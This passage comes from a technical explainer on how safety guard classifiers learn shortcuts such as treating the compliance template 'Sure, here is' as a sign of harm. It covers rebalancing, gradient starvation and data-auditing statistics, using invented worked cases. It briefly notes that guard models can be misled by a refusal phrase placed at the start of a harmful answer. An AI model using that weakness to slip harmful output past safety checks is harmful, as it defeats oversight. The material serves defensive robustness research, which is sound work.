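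If the training data contains no harmless answers with the template, it cannot show which of two rules is correct. One rule flags only answers with harmful content, and the other also flags any answer with the template. Both flag every harmful answer and pass every refusal, so they agree on all the training examples, and adding more refusals and harmful compliances would not distinguish them. They disagree on the missing examples, such as a chicken recipe that opens with "Sure, here is".

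Sevi and Laulainen (2026), in *Stable but Hidden*, prove a general version of this argument for predicting the properties of materials. Their case is two chemical elements that researchers have measured separately but never together. Let h(x) be a function that is zero on every kind of example in the data and non-zero on the missing combination. If g is one possible answer, then g + λh and g − λh fit the data equally well for any number λ. Whatever method the learner uses, its expected squared error on the missing combination is, in the worst case, at least

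λ² E[h(x)²]

where E is the average over examples of that combination. In the invented example, suppose that the correct harm score for harmless answers with the template could be either 0 or 1 as far as the data can tell. Then g is 0.5 and λh is 0.5, so the bound is 0.25, the error of a classifier that always says 50%. In the worst case, no training method can do better.

Pretraining helps somewhat, because a language model has been trained on many recipes and may already tend to classify them as harmless. Sevi and Laulainen accept that pretraining supplies such prior knowledge, but the labels still don't confirm it. They also show that several models can make the same wrong prediction about the missing combination because they share the same prior tendency. In their tests on materials, disagreement between models did not reliably predict which combinations would have large errors. If several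 guard models had all trained on data with the same gap, their agreement on templated recipes would therefore be weak evidence that they are right.

*Change is Hard* (2023), a comparison of 20 training methods on 12 datasets, likewise treats features with no training examples as a separate problem, which it calls attribute generalization. The closest measured case in guard models is WildGuard, whose training data has no harmful refusals of harmful prompts. Of the nine guard models Feng and colleagues tested, WildGuard was the most easily misled by a refusal phrase at the start of a harmful answer.

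Only new examples of the missing combination can settle the question, and a few may be enough. In Sevi and Laulainen's theory, if the missing part of the answer depends on r unknown quantities, the error after m well-chosen measurements is proportional to r/m. The effect of one phrase on harmless answers might depend on only a few such quantities, though nobody has tested this for guard models.

### When balancing removes the link

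If all the cells have examples, a developer can balance the template and the label together. *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (2021) describes a version that drops examples until every combination of label and feature is equally common. For Case B, this would leave 120 answers in each of four groups, or 480 of the original 3,800. Weighting keeps all the examples. Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness*, define the balanced distribution by giving each example the weight

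P(Y) P(Z) / P(Y, Z)

where Y is the label and Z is the unwanted feature, here the template. This makes Y and Z independent. In Case B, the weights are as follows:

| Group | Count | Weight | Weighted count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, with template | 1,440 | 0.51 | 739 |
| Harmful, without template | 360 | 2.95 | 1,061 |
| Unharmful, with template | 120 | 6.84 | 821 |
| Unharmful, without template | 1,880 | 0.63 | 1,179 |

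The template now accounts for 41% of the weight under each label, so its likelihood ratio is 1. A classifier trained on these weights may or may not ignore the template.

Schrouff and colleagues show that balancing can work. They trained networks to tell whether a handwritten digit was smaller or larger than 5, using images with a band of red or blue noise whose colour usually matched the label. The networks scored 94% on similar images, 72% when the colour was uninformative, and 38% in the worst combination of colour and digit. After balancing, the last two figures rose to 88% and 84%.

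They also derive two conditions that together guarantee success for the best possible classifier trained on the balanced data. The conditions divide an answer into its core content, which determines harm and is not influenced by the template, and everything else in the text:

- Among answers with the same label, the core content does not depend on whether the template is present.
- Among answers that all have the template, or all lack it, the rest of the text gives no information about the label or the core content.

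The coloured digits meet both conditions. The band's colour has no effect on how someone writes a 7, and once the colour is known, the exact pattern of noise gives no further information about the digit. The conditions are sufficient for balancing to succeed, but not necessary.

The invented example breaks the second condition because of the refusals. Among answers without the template, wording such as "I cannot help with that" still predicts the unharmful label. Refusal is a second factor, linked to both the label and the template, that the weights don't account for. Schrouff and colleagues identify this as a cause of failure. They added a green cross, correlated with both the label and the colour, to the digit images, and then balanced only the colour. The networks scored 77% on data like their training set, but 65% when neither the cross nor the colour predicted the label.

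In the weighted version of Case B, a classifier could learn to treat the template as a sign of safety. Suppose it can already recognise refusals, so it only has to separate harmful compliances from benign ones. Among compliances with the template, the harmful ones have a weight of 739 and the benign ones 821, so 47% are harmful. Among those without it, the harmful ones have a weight of 1,061 and the benign ones only 50, because most of the unharmful answers without the template are refusals. That makes 95% of them harmful, so the classifier would count a missing template as evidence of harm, even in a recipe that simply starts with the ingredients.

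The developer could instead match the template rates among compliances alone. Weighting harmful answers with the template by 0.75 and those without it by 2 lowers the harmful rate to 60%, the same as the benign rate. But the likelihood ratio over the whole training set would still be 10, because the refusals never use the template. For the same reason, no set of weights can make the template independent of both the label and the type of response. The developer would need to add new refusals that use the template, such as "Sure, here is why I can't help with that". Keeping more benign compliances would also lower the overall ratio, to about 1.2 with all 8,000 of them and matched rates.

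The direction of cause and effect matters too. A digit determines what its image looks like, but many safety labels are determined by the text, because an annotator reads a finished answer and then judges it. Schrouff and colleagues expect their conditions to fail for most tasks where the input determines the label. They tested one such task by altering common words in reviews, so that "the" became "thexxxx" or "theyyyy" depending on the unwanted feature, and then training a language model to predict whether shoppers had rated each review as helpful.

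Balancing only the labels, as in Case A, gave an accuracy of 66% on data like the training set, 56% when the altered words were uninformative, and 9% in the worst group. Balancing the words and labels together raised accuracy in the worst group to 40%, so the model relied less on surface wording, but accuracy on data like the training set fell to 57%. Guard datasets may fall between the two kinds of task, because developers often instruct a model to write a harmful answer and then have a judge label the result.

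Even when the data meet the conditions, the network has to learn a representation that lets it separate the content from the template. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) gives some reason for optimism. In its experiments on synthetic data, weakening the correlation with the label made some features harder to recover from the network's internal representation, while features that were necessary but not sufficient for the label stayed easy to recover. A compliance template should belong to the first group, because removing it does not change the correct label.

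## Why training settles on the phrase instead of the content

In Case B, where the developer dropped most of the benign compliances, the rule "template means harmful" classifies 87% of the training examples correctly. Judging the content would classify all of them correctly. A classifier may still come to rely on the template, because networks tend to learn easy features first, and learning an easy feature reduces the pressure to learn others. The experiments behind this account used images, number puzzles, online comments and sentence pairs, not refusals or compliance templates, so applying the results to guard models is an inference.

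### How the template gets ahead

Suppose two answers in Case B open with "Sure, here is a step-by-step guide". One contains a phishing scam and the other a chicken recipe. Before training, the classifier gives each a 50% probability of being harmful. Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce the loss, which for one answer is −log p, where p is the probability the classifier gives to the correct label. The gradient of the loss sets the direction and size of each adjustment, and an answer's contribution to it grows with its error:

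error = |label − predicted probability of harm|

The label is 1 for harmful answers and 0 for unharmful ones, so both answers start with an error of 0.5.

If the template is a present-or-absent feature, the 1,440 harmful answers that contain it push its weight up and the 120 unharmful ones push it down, for a net initial push of (1,440 − 120) × 0.5 = 660. Harmful content has no standard wording. If the 1,800 harmful answers were split equally among 20 topics, a feature specific to phishing would appear in only 90 of them and start with a push of 45. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) derived this effect of frequency in a simplified network and named it gradient starvation, because frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones.

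The table shows the errors once the classifier has fitted the template and nothing else.

| Group | Answers | Predicted probability of harm | Error per answer | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, with template | 1,440 | 92% | 0.08 | 111 |
| Unharmful, with template | 120 | 92% | 0.92 | 111 |
| Harmful, without template | 360 | 16% | 0.84 | 302 |
| Unharmful, without template | 1,880 | 16% | 0.16 | 302 |

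The total error has fallen from 1,900 to 826. The error on templated harmful answers, such as the phishing scam, has fallen from 720 to 111. These answers are 80% of the harmful ones, so most examples of harmful content now have little influence on training. The error on the recipe has risen from 0.5 to 0.92. The exceptions to the rule (harmless answers with the template and harmful answers without it) make up an eighth of the training set but half of the remaining error.

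Refusal cues are just as easy to learn. Labeling every non-refusal harmful would classify 95% of Case B correctly, and the starting push on a refusal cue is 900. A network would probably learn both kinds of phrase early. Both rules would wrongly label the recipe harmful, because it has the template and is not a refusal.

The network can reduce the error on the recipe by learning to judge content or by memorising the recipe. In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues illustrate memorisation with a linear classifier on artificial data. Each example has a core feature that determines the label, a spurious feature that usually agrees with it, and 1,200 random noise features. The classifier could label almost every example correctly from the core feature alone, but it learns the spurious feature faster because that feature has a larger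 scale. It then uses the spurious feature for most examples and identifies the exceptions by their noise, so it does badly on new exceptions, whose noise is different. The network could similarly identify the recipe by an unusual ingredient.

### How completely one feature can starve another

Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020) give a more general account in *Gradient Starvation*. Let sᵢ be the strength of feature i in the training data and zⱼ the trained network's response to feature j. Feature i starves feature j if

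dzⱼ / d(sᵢ²) < 0

which means that strengthening feature i weakens the network's response to feature j. For a linearised network trained on the loss described above, they prove that the stronger of two features starves the weaker one if the network's learning of the two is coupled.

They also trained a small network to separate two groups of points on a plane. When a narrow gap separated the groups from left to right, the network used only the points' horizontal position. Shifting the points slightly closed the gap, and the network then used the vertical position too. While the gap was open, neither longer training nor standard forms of regularisation made the network use both positions.

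Case B resembles the arrangement without a gap because its template has exceptions, so starvation should be only partial. Starvation would be nearly complete if the developer had dropped every benign compliance and every harmful answer had the template.

Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, measured the effect on CivilComments, a set of online comments with toxicity labels, in which mentions of demographic groups are a spurious feature. In an ordinary classifier, the gradient from majority examples quickly vanished. The gradient from the minority group, toxic comments about Black people, started high but eventually decayed too.

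They compared this with a generative classifier, which learns to predict the words of a comment given its label. It classifies a new comment by picking the label that makes the text more probable. Because it has to model the whole text, it can't stop learning once it has found one useful phrase, and its gradients did not fade in either group. The two classifiers had the same architecture and size. On comments like the training data, the ordinary classifier scored 91.4% and the generative one 79.8%. In the worst group, the ordinary classifier scored 35.7% and the generative one 61.4%.

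Guard models that read an answer and then write "safe" or "unsafe" are ordinary classifiers in this sense, even though they are language models. In a generative version trained on Case B, the template would add ln 13.3, or about 2.6, to the recipe's score for harm, but the rest of the recipe could outweigh it. However, losing almost 12 points on typical comments would be a serious drawback for a guard model. Li and colleagues also found that the advantage reversed on artificial data when the core feature was noisier, and harm labels are often noisy.

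### Whether the classifier learns the content later

A classifier that starts by relying on the template may still learn to judge content. Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024) studied this in *Complexity Matters* using strings of +1s and −1s. In one set of experiments, the label was the product of the numbers in certain positions, and the spurious feature was the product of the numbers in a smaller, separate set of positions. Products of more numbers are harder to learn, so the researchers could vary the difficulty of each feature separately from how often the two features agreed.

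With an unlimited supply of new examples, the network eventually learned the correct rule even when the spurious feature agreed with the label 99% of the time. Learning the rule took longer when the spurious feature was easier to learn or agreed with the label more often, and on limited data this delay led to worse accuracy. The delay was small until agreement passed a threshold, then grew sharply.

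The network kept the spurious feature after learning the correct rule. Separate groups of neurons handled the feature and the rule, and the weights on the spurious group stayed largely stable, especially when the correlation was strong. A guard model could similarly learn to recognise phishing and still raise its harm score for "Sure, here is". In another version of the task, which networks learn in stages, the network learned both features at the same time, so it is a simplification to say that training finishes with the template before it starts on the content.

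### When balancing the labels makes things worse

Repeating or upweighting rare examples gives them more influence, which might counter this process, but LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024) found in *The Group Robustness is in the Details* that the benefit can disappear during a long training run. They compared dropping random examples from the larger classes (subsetting), drawing from each class equally often (upsampling) and multiplying the loss on the smaller class by the ratio of the class sizes (upweighting).

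They fine-tuned pretrained networks on four datasets. The last column gives the method with the best worst-group accuracy, meaning accuracy on the combination of label and spurious feature where the model does worst.

| Dataset | Task | Spurious feature | Class ratio | Best method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Land bird or water bird | Background | 3.31 : 1 | Mixture, 81.1% |
| CelebA | Blond or not | Gender | 5.71 : 1 | Subsetting, 74.1% |
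| CivilComments | Toxic or not | Mention of a demographic group | 7.85 : 1 | Mixture, 77.6% |
| MultiNLI | Whether one sentence contradicts another, follows from it or neither | Negation words | Already balanced | Not compared |

On CelebA and CivilComments, worst-group accuracy under upsampling and upweighting collapsed during training and ended no better than without balancing. LaBonte and colleagues believe that the models overfitted the smallest group within the smaller class. In CelebA, this group is blond men, who appear in 1,387 of the 162,770 training images. Upsampling shows the model each of these images nearly six times as often as each non-blond one, but men are still only 6% of the blond examples. As in Case A, rebalancing the labels does not change the mix within each label.

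Subsetting did better on CelebA because it keeps every blond man and raises their share of the data from 0.9% to 2.9%. It did worse on Waterbirds, where randomly dropping land birds, the larger class, cuts the 184 pictured on water to about 56. This suggests that a guard developer can safely drop unharmful answers at random if about half of them use the template, as in the original traffic, because plenty of those will remain. If most unharmful answers are refusals, random dropping could remove many of the few recipes that show the template is harmless.

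The mixture method drops part of the larger class, then upsamples the smaller class until the two are balanced. The model sees more of the larger class than with subsetting, and fewer repeated examples than with upsampling alone. The best class ratio before upsampling was 3:1 on CivilComments and 2:1 on Waterbirds, and the method beat the other three on both datasets. On CelebA it did not beat subsetting, but it greatly reduced the collapse. Choosing the method by accuracy on the worst class, which requires no labels for the spurious feature, led to the same choice on all three datasets.

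LaBonte and colleagues also tested models from about 3 million to 100 million parameters. Larger models generally had better worst-group accuracy, but only with a suitable balancing method. Even with balanced classes, the networks' internal representations varied more for minority groups than for majority groups in the same class, which may contribute to the remaining gap.

### Why simple balancing had looked competitive

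Idrissi and colleagues had balanced either the labels or the groups in the same four datasets and found this competitive with more elaborate methods. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent, and the last column shows how many points the average fell without early stopping or strong weight decay (a penalty on large weights).

| Balancing | Average over four datasets | CivilComments | Fall with weak regularisation |
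|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.5 | 61.3 | 9.4 |
| Labels, by resampling | 76.2 | 67.5 | 6.5 |
| Labels, by dropping | 69.6 | 51.2 | 8.5 |
| Groups, by resampling | 78.4 | 72.0 | 12.0 |
| Groups, by dropping | 78.8 | 71.8 | 1.5 |

The two studies' results are mostly consistent once we account for when training stopped. Idrissi and colleagues tried 50 combinations of settings for each method and chose the best one, along with the stopping point, using validation data with group labels. Under resampling, worst-group accuracy peaked early and then declined, which resembles the collapse that LaBonte and colleagues saw when they trained to completion with standard settings. LaBonte and colleagues agree that well-tuned early stopping appears to prevent the collapse. But choosing the stopping point is difficult without group labels. When Idrissi and colleagues chose by average accuracy instead, worst-group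 accuracy fell by 10 to 24 points, depending on the method.

Early stopping also makes resampling more like dropping examples. The best group-resampled model on CelebA stopped after three epochs (passes through the data), when it had seen only 44% of the majority examples. With enough training, reweighting can lose its effect altogether. If a linear classifier can separate the training data perfectly and has no regularisation, its final boundary depends only on the examples nearest to it, whatever their weights, though dropping examples can still move it.

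Idrissi and colleagues advise against balancing labels by dropping examples, but LaBonte and colleagues found it worked best on CelebA and blame its failures on small groups within the larger class. Small groups explain the failure on Waterbirds but not the 51.2% on CivilComments, where the smaller group makes up 38% of the non-toxic comments.

MultiNLI is closest to the template problem, because its spurious feature is a short list of words such as "never" and "nothing". These words appear in only 7% of the training pairs, but 76% of the pairs that contain them are contradictions. Resampling the groups raised worst-group accuracy only from 67.6% to 69.6%, while a method that focuses on the group with the highest loss reached 78.0%. Idrissi and colleagues suggest that balancing works best when the spurious feature helps with most of the data. The template appears in 41% of Case B, so balancing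 might help more there.

### What the collapsed models had learned

In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (December 2025), Hill, LaBonte and colleagues attributed the collapse to training dynamics rather than to the class proportions themselves. They kept each trained network's internal features and retrained only its final layer on separate data with balanced classes. On CelebA, this raised a model that had done very poorly under upweighting to about the level of the best balanced one. The network must therefore have learned features that could identify blond men but used them badly. Qiu and colleagues likewise found that networks can hold both the core and the spurious feature.

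Retraining the last layer helped mainly when the new data balanced the groups better than the original training set did. When the balance was the same, retraining gave no significant gain. For a guard model, this suggests that having enough templated recipes in the data matters more than the retraining itself.

### How scarce examples create shortcuts by chance

Hackstein and Bender (2025), in *Imbalanced Classification through the Lens of Spurious Correlations*, argue that class imbalance can also produce shortcuts of its own. Suppose an irrelevant feature is present in half of all answers. The chance that it takes the same value in all n harmful examples is

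2^(1−n)

If a feature is equally likely to be present or absent, the chance that ten harmful answers all match on it is 1 in 512, so among 5,000 independent features about ten would match by chance. Harmless answers can show that such a match is a coincidence, because about half of them share it too. Upweighting the ten harmful answers doesn't help, because it adds no information about which of their shared features matters.

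The argument does not explain why a template would appear in most of a large set of harmful answers, but it could apply to a rare risk category with only a few examples. Hackstein and Bender tested a related case with tissue images, where one hospital supplied 90% of the smaller class and 10% of the larger one. With 100 images in the smaller class, adding images to the larger class at first raised average accuracy across the groups, but accuracy fell again at a ratio of 30 to 1. As with the empty cell, the most useful additions to guard data would be harmless answers that use the template.

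### A case where a strong shortcut helped

In *When Data Imbalance Helps*, Chou and Hoang (2026) report results that seem to contradict the case for balancing. They trained small transformers, the type of network used in language models, to tell whether the sum of five whole numbers was odd or even. The shortcut was to check only whether the largest number was odd or even. They varied how often the shortcut gave the right answer in training, then tested the networks on 2,048 examples where it was always wrong. A run counted as generalising if it got all of these right at any recorded point. The table gives the share of 30 runs that did so. Heads are the parallel units that decide which inputs a layer attends to.

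| Network | Shortcut right in 50% | Right in 70% | Right in 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, one head | 33% | 7% | 0% |
| One layer, two heads | 10% | 10% | 3% |
| Two layers, one head | 10% | 27% | 53% |
| Two layers, two heads | 0% | 43% | 77% |

The proposed explanation starts from the same vanishing gradients. At 90%, the networks quickly learned the shortcut, and the examples it explained then contributed little to the gradient. By the end of training, the gradient from the exceptions was about 9 times as large as the gradient from those examples in the smallest network, and 17 times as large in the largest. Chou and Hoang suggest that the two-layer networks had enough capacity to use this gradient to learn the correct rule, while the one-layer networks kept using the shortcut. They describe their evidence as correlational.

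If they are right, a few exceptions can push a network towards the correct rule as well as towards memorisation. But the experiment gives little reason to leave a guard dataset unbalanced. A shortcut that is right half the time carries no information, so the networks that failed at 50% did so because the rule was hard to learn. When a smaller range of numbers made the task easier, the largest network succeeded in all ten runs at 50%. Recognising a phishing scam is probably easier for a pretrained language model than learning odd and even sums is for an untrained network.

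The shortcut was also part of the answer. The largest number is one of the five in the sum, so learning whether it is odd may be a step towards the correct rule. Recognising "Sure, here is" doesn't bring a classifier closer to recognising phishing, so the template is more like the spurious feature in the experiments by Qiu and colleagues. That feature occupied separate positions from the core feature and slowed the learning of the core feature.

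The benefit was also fragile. With stronger weight decay, 21 of 30 runs of the largest network generalised at 90%, but 15 of them later went back to nearly relying on the shortcut. On one of the four tasks that Chou and Hoang tried, a one-layer network did better than any two-layer one. They did not test resampling methods directly, so their results don't show how those methods compare with leaving the data alone.

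### Which parts should carry over to guard models

The shrinking gradients are the part most likely to carry over to guard models, because they follow from the loss function, and a guard model trained to write "unsafe" normally uses the same kind of loss on that word. How much the gradients shrink depends on how many exceptions the data contains. Pretraining may weaken the template's head start, because the model already has features for many kinds of harmful content. It is unlikely to remove the head start, since the networks that LaBonte and colleagues fine-tuned were also pretrained.

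The collapse under upsampling is less certain for guard models. LaBonte and colleagues trained on CivilComments for 20 epochs, while a developer may fine-tune a guard model for only a few. But heavy repetition can cancel the benefit of fewer epochs. With the 49 copies in Case A, each harmful answer would appear 147 times in three epochs.

A developer can look for memorisation by tracking the loss on templated harmless answers separately, in both the training set and held-out data. If the loss falls on the training answers but stays high on the held-out ones, the classifier is probably memorising the exceptions instead of learning that the template is harmless.

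## Auditing the training data before training

A developer can look for possible shortcuts before training by counting how often each type of answer and each stock phrase appears under each label. Comparing the counts from before and after rebalancing shows what the rebalancing changed. The counts can show that a shortcut is available, but not whether a classifier will rely on it.

### Response types by label

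The simplest audit is a table showing how often each response type appears under each label. Feng and colleagues published these counts for the answers to harmful prompts in two datasets.

| Response and label | WildGuardMix | GR-Train |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal, unharmful | 10,651 (50.0%) | 19,636 (45.6%) |
| Compliance, unharmful | 2,294 (10.8%) | 2,833 (6.6%) |
| Compliance, harmful | 8,341 (39.2%) | 20,491 (47.6%) |
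| Refusal, harmful | 0 | 114 (0.3%) |
| Total | 21,286 | 43,074 |

By these counts, 78% of compliances in WildGuardMix and 88% in GR-Train are harmful, as mentioned earlier. A rule that flagged every compliance and passed every refusal would correctly label 89% of these WildGuardMix answers and 93% of the GR-Train answers without using their content.

The table also gives a likelihood ratio for compliance. All of the harmful answers in WildGuardMix are compliances, compared with 17.7% of the unharmful ones, which is a ratio of 5.6. In GR-Train the ratio is 7.9. Refusals rarely open with "Sure, here is", so the ratio for a template is approximately

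LR(template) = LR(compliance) × P(template | harmful compliance) / P(template | unharmful compliance)

Among the harmful prompts in WildGuardMix, the compliance template would predict harm unless harmless compliances contained it at least 5.6 times as often as harmful ones. Feng and colleagues counted response types, not phrases, so the actual ratio is unknown.

Adding benign prompts weakens the link between compliance and harm. WildGuardMix also has 7,270 benign prompts, each with one refusal and one compliance. If all of those answers are unharmful, adding them lowers the harmful share of compliances from 78% to 47% and the likelihood ratio from 5.6 to 2.9. Adding only the benign compliances would lower the ratio further, to 2.1, because the benign refusals increase the share of unharmful answers that are refusals. The ratio can't reach 1 while every harmful answer is a compliance and some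 unharmful answers are refusals. Lowering it to 1.1 would take about 104,000 benign compliances with no further refusals.

The published counts cover only examples whose written reasoning agreed with their final label. This filter may have removed ambiguous answers, and harmful refusals could easily be among them. A developer should count the examples that the classifier will train on, after all filtering and copying. If the training loss weights examples, the developer should add up the weights instead.

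### Scoring a single phrase

To find out which phrases predict the label, a developer can make a small table for each one. Let a be the number of harmful answers with the phrase and b the number without it, and let c and d be the same counts for unharmful answers. The odds ratio is

OR = (a × d) / (b × c)

A value of 1 means no association. The odds ratio is usually further from 1 than the likelihood ratio, because it also accounts for what the phrase's absence predicts.

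Odds ratios are unreliable for rare phrases. Suppose 50 of 100 answers are harmful, and a phrase appears in five answers, all of them harmful. The odds ratio is infinite, but the pattern could be a coincidence. A one-sided Fisher's exact test gives the probability that at least this many of the answers containing the phrase would be harmful if the phrase and the label were unrelated and the totals stayed the same. Here that probability is 2.8%, the number of ways to choose five answers from the 50 harmful ones divided by the number of ways to choose five from all 100.

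That would pass the usual 5% threshold, but a developer who tested 1,000 such phrases would expect about 28 of them to do the same by chance. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests. The less strict Benjamini-Hochberg correction sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, compares the i-th with i × 0.05 / m, and accepts every phrase up to the last one whose p-value is at or below that limit. This limits the expected share of false findings among the accepted phrases, which seems good enough for an audit whose findings will go through further tests.

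Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, proposed a test that combines the strength of an association with the amount of evidence for it. They argue that in tasks that require understanding language, no single word should predict the label, because meaning depends on how words combine. Their z-statistic measures how far a word departs from this ideal:

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀) / n)

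For guard data, n is the number of answers with the phrase, p̂ is the share of them that are harmful, and p₀ is the share expected if the phrase carried no information. Gardner and colleagues applied the test to SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs with the same three labels as MultiNLI, and set p₀ to one third. They tested 28,000 words at a 1% significance level with a Bonferroni correction, which requires a z of about 5.

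With two equally common labels, a phrase that appears 100 times needs 75% of its appearances under one label to reach that threshold, while a phrase that appears 10,000 times needs only 52.5%. The test therefore picks up common words that lean slightly towards one label, which a ranking by p̂ alone would miss. *CKBP v2* (2023), a benchmark of commonsense knowledge, applied the test to its own 3,852 words, ignoring any that appeared fewer than 20 times, and found 83 associated with a label.

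### One phrase before and after rebalancing

In the invented traffic used earlier, 4,960 answers have the template, and 3.2% of them are harmful, compared with 2% of all answers. The z-statistic is then

z = (0.0323 − 0.02) / √(0.02 × 0.98 / 4,960) = 6.2

If the developer had set p₀ to 0.5 out of habit, z would have been −66, and the template would have looked like overwhelming evidence of safety only because most answers are harmless. The table repeats the calculation for rebalanced versions of the data.

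| Version | Harmful with / without template | Unharmful with / without template | Odds ratio | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original traffic | 160 / 40 | 4,800 / 5,000 | 4.2 | 6.2 |
| Case A: harmful answers repeated | 7,840 / 1,960 | 4,800 / 5,000 | 4.2 | 27.0 |
| Labels balanced by dropping unharmful answers | 160 / 40 | 98 / 102 | 4.2 | 3.9 |
| Case B: most benign compliances dropped | 1,440 / 360 | 120 / 1,880 | 63 | 35.5 |
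| Case B, each distinct answer counted once | 160 / 40 | 120 / 1,880 | 63 | 28.0 |

Balancing the labels leaves the odds ratio at 4.2, whether the developer repeats harmful answers or drops unharmful ones. But repeating answers raises z to 27, because the formula counts each copy as new evidence, and dropping answers lowers it to 3.9. This is below the threshold of 5, so a developer who looked only at significance might conclude that dropping answers had removed the association. Gardner and colleagues saw the same effect in SNLI, where a random quarter of the data had far fewer significant words than the full set.

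The odds ratio is therefore better for comparing versions of a dataset, while Fisher's test or z, calculated on distinct answers, shows whether there is enough data to trust the ratio. In Case B the odds ratio rises fifteenfold, and z stays at 28 even without the copies, so this association is new and well supported.

Gardner and colleagues also give a formula for how selection produces such associations. Suppose a phrase starts out equally common under two equally common labels, and the person collecting the data rejects a share r of the unharmful examples that contain it. The harmful share of the remaining examples with the phrase is

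1 / (2 − r)

Rejecting half of the benign compliances raises the harmful share from 50% to 67%. Rejecting 39 out of 40 of them, as the developer in Case B did, raises it to 98%. Collecting more data in the same way does not lower the share and only makes the association easier to detect.

Removing examples to eliminate one shortcut can also create another. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) warn that if a developer deleted every contradiction containing the word "no", the word would then appear mostly under the other two labels and become a clue to those. Deleting every harmful answer that has the template would similarly make the template a clue that an answer is safe, so the developer needs to repeat the audit after each change.

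None of these statistics can distinguish a stock phrase from harmful content. A list of high-scoring phrases from a guard dataset would probably mix "Sure, here is" with phrases about phishing and weapons, and someone would have to apply the irrelevance condition to each phrase by hand.

### Baselines that see only part of the input

Phrase statistics cover only the phrases the developer thought to test. A partial-input baseline avoids this limitation. The developer trains a simple classifier on a part of each example that should not be enough to determine the label, then checks whether the classifier does better than guessing.

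Gururangan and colleagues made the method well known by applying it to SNLI and MultiNLI. Crowd workers built these datasets by reading a sentence and writing three more: one that must be true given the first, one that might be true and one that must be false. Since the label describes how two sentences relate, the second sentence alone should reveal little about it. Gururangan and colleagues trained fastText, a simple classifier based on words and word pairs, on only the second sentences. It was correct on 67.0% of SNLI and 53.9% of MultiNLI, compared with 34.3% and 35.4% for always choosing the most common label.

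The workers' habits explained much of this. They often wrote a false sentence by adding a negation, and one that might be true by adding a purpose, such as "to catch a stick". Sentences that might be true also tended to be longer. The problem extended beyond these two datasets. *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets* (2019) cites a parallel study in which similar baselines did better than always guessing the most common label on six of ten datasets.

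For a response classifier, the most direct version of this baseline uses only the opening sentence of the response. On the harmful prompts in WildGuardMix, it could score 89% by recognising refusals alone, so that score would not be evidence of a compliance template. The developer should therefore also train and score the baseline on the compliances alone. Labelling every compliance harmful would score 78%, so a clearly higher score would mean that harmful and harmless compliances open differently. The cause might be a template or an opening that already contains instructions, and reading the openings that the baseline classifies most confidently should show which.

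A baseline trained only on prompts shows how much the classifier could gain by ignoring the answer. A ranking measure such as the AUC can reveal this gain when accuracy hides it. In WildGuardMix, about 23% of all answers are harmful, and even among answers to harmful prompts only 39% are. A baseline that used only whether the prompt was harmful would therefore label every answer unharmful. Its accuracy would be 77%, the same as guessing "unharmful" every time without seeing the prompt. Its AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen unharmful one (with ties counting as half), would be 0.76, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

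A third option is to train a model on word counts from the whole answer. A high score is less worrying here, because the counts include words that describe real harm. The model is useful mainly for its weights, which identify words and short phrases that the developer can test one at a time.

### Scoring the baseline on the original proportions

A developer who trains and tests a baseline on rebalanced data can't tell whether a high score comes from the answers or from the rebalancing. The developer can find out by scoring the same baseline again on held-out examples in their original proportions.

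For a baseline that sees only whether the template is present, the AUC is

(1 + P(template | harmful) − P(template | unharmful)) / 2

This gives an AUC of 0.87 on the data from Case B but only 0.66 on the original traffic, so most of the template's apparent predictive value came from dropping benign compliances. In Case A the AUC is 0.66 on both. If a baseline scores high on both sets, the shortcut was already in the answers as collected. Undoing the resampling would not remove it, so the developer would need to check which models wrote the answers.

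Accuracy would also be misleading in this comparison. On the original traffic, flagging every templated answer is 52% accurate, while flagging nothing is 98% accurate, mostly because harm is rare.

### What a baseline's score can and cannot establish

A high score shows that a clue exists, but a classifier that sees the whole input may not rely on it. Gururangan and colleagues split the SNLI test set into examples that their baseline got right (easy) and wrong (hard). The best of three full models scored 93.4% on the easy examples and 72.7% on the hard ones. The researchers concluded that such models rely heavily on the clues.

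The split can also be read less pessimistically. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) points out that a model's accuracy minus a baseline's equals its gains (examples only the model gets right) minus its losses (examples only the baseline gets right). For the best SNLI model, gains are about 24% of the test set and losses about 4%. The model must therefore have learned a good deal that the baseline could not, although the hard examples leave plenty of room for it to rely on the clues as well.

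Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested this more directly. They took examples that a partial-input baseline classified correctly and edited the other part of the input so that the correct label changed. A model that relied only on clues in the unedited part would have kept its old answer. Although their training data was full of such clues, the models given the full input used the edited context, even when a strong clue pointed to the old label.

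A low score from a partial-input baseline does not prove that the data is clean. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (2019) shows, on artificial and real datasets, that some easily exploited patterns are visible only in the full input. In guard data, the template might predict a harmful label after harmful prompts and a harmless label after benign ones. These two correlations would cancel out for a baseline given only the openings of responses, and a baseline given only prompts would miss the template. A classifier given both could still learn to flag any templated answer to a harmful prompt, even a harmless one such as the crayon guide to forging a concert ticket.

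The comparison with sentence pairs also has limits. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) notes that predicting the relation between two sentences from only one of them is an ill-defined task, so any success has to come from clues in the data. But a complete answer often shows on its own whether it is harmful, so a baseline that sees whole answers without their prompts may score well by recognizing harmful content.

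### How UNMASK moves from association to reliance

*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automated every step from finding patterns in a dataset to checking whether a trained model uses them. The main experiment used the MultiNLI dataset and two pretrained language models, BERT and RoBERTa, fine-tuned on it.

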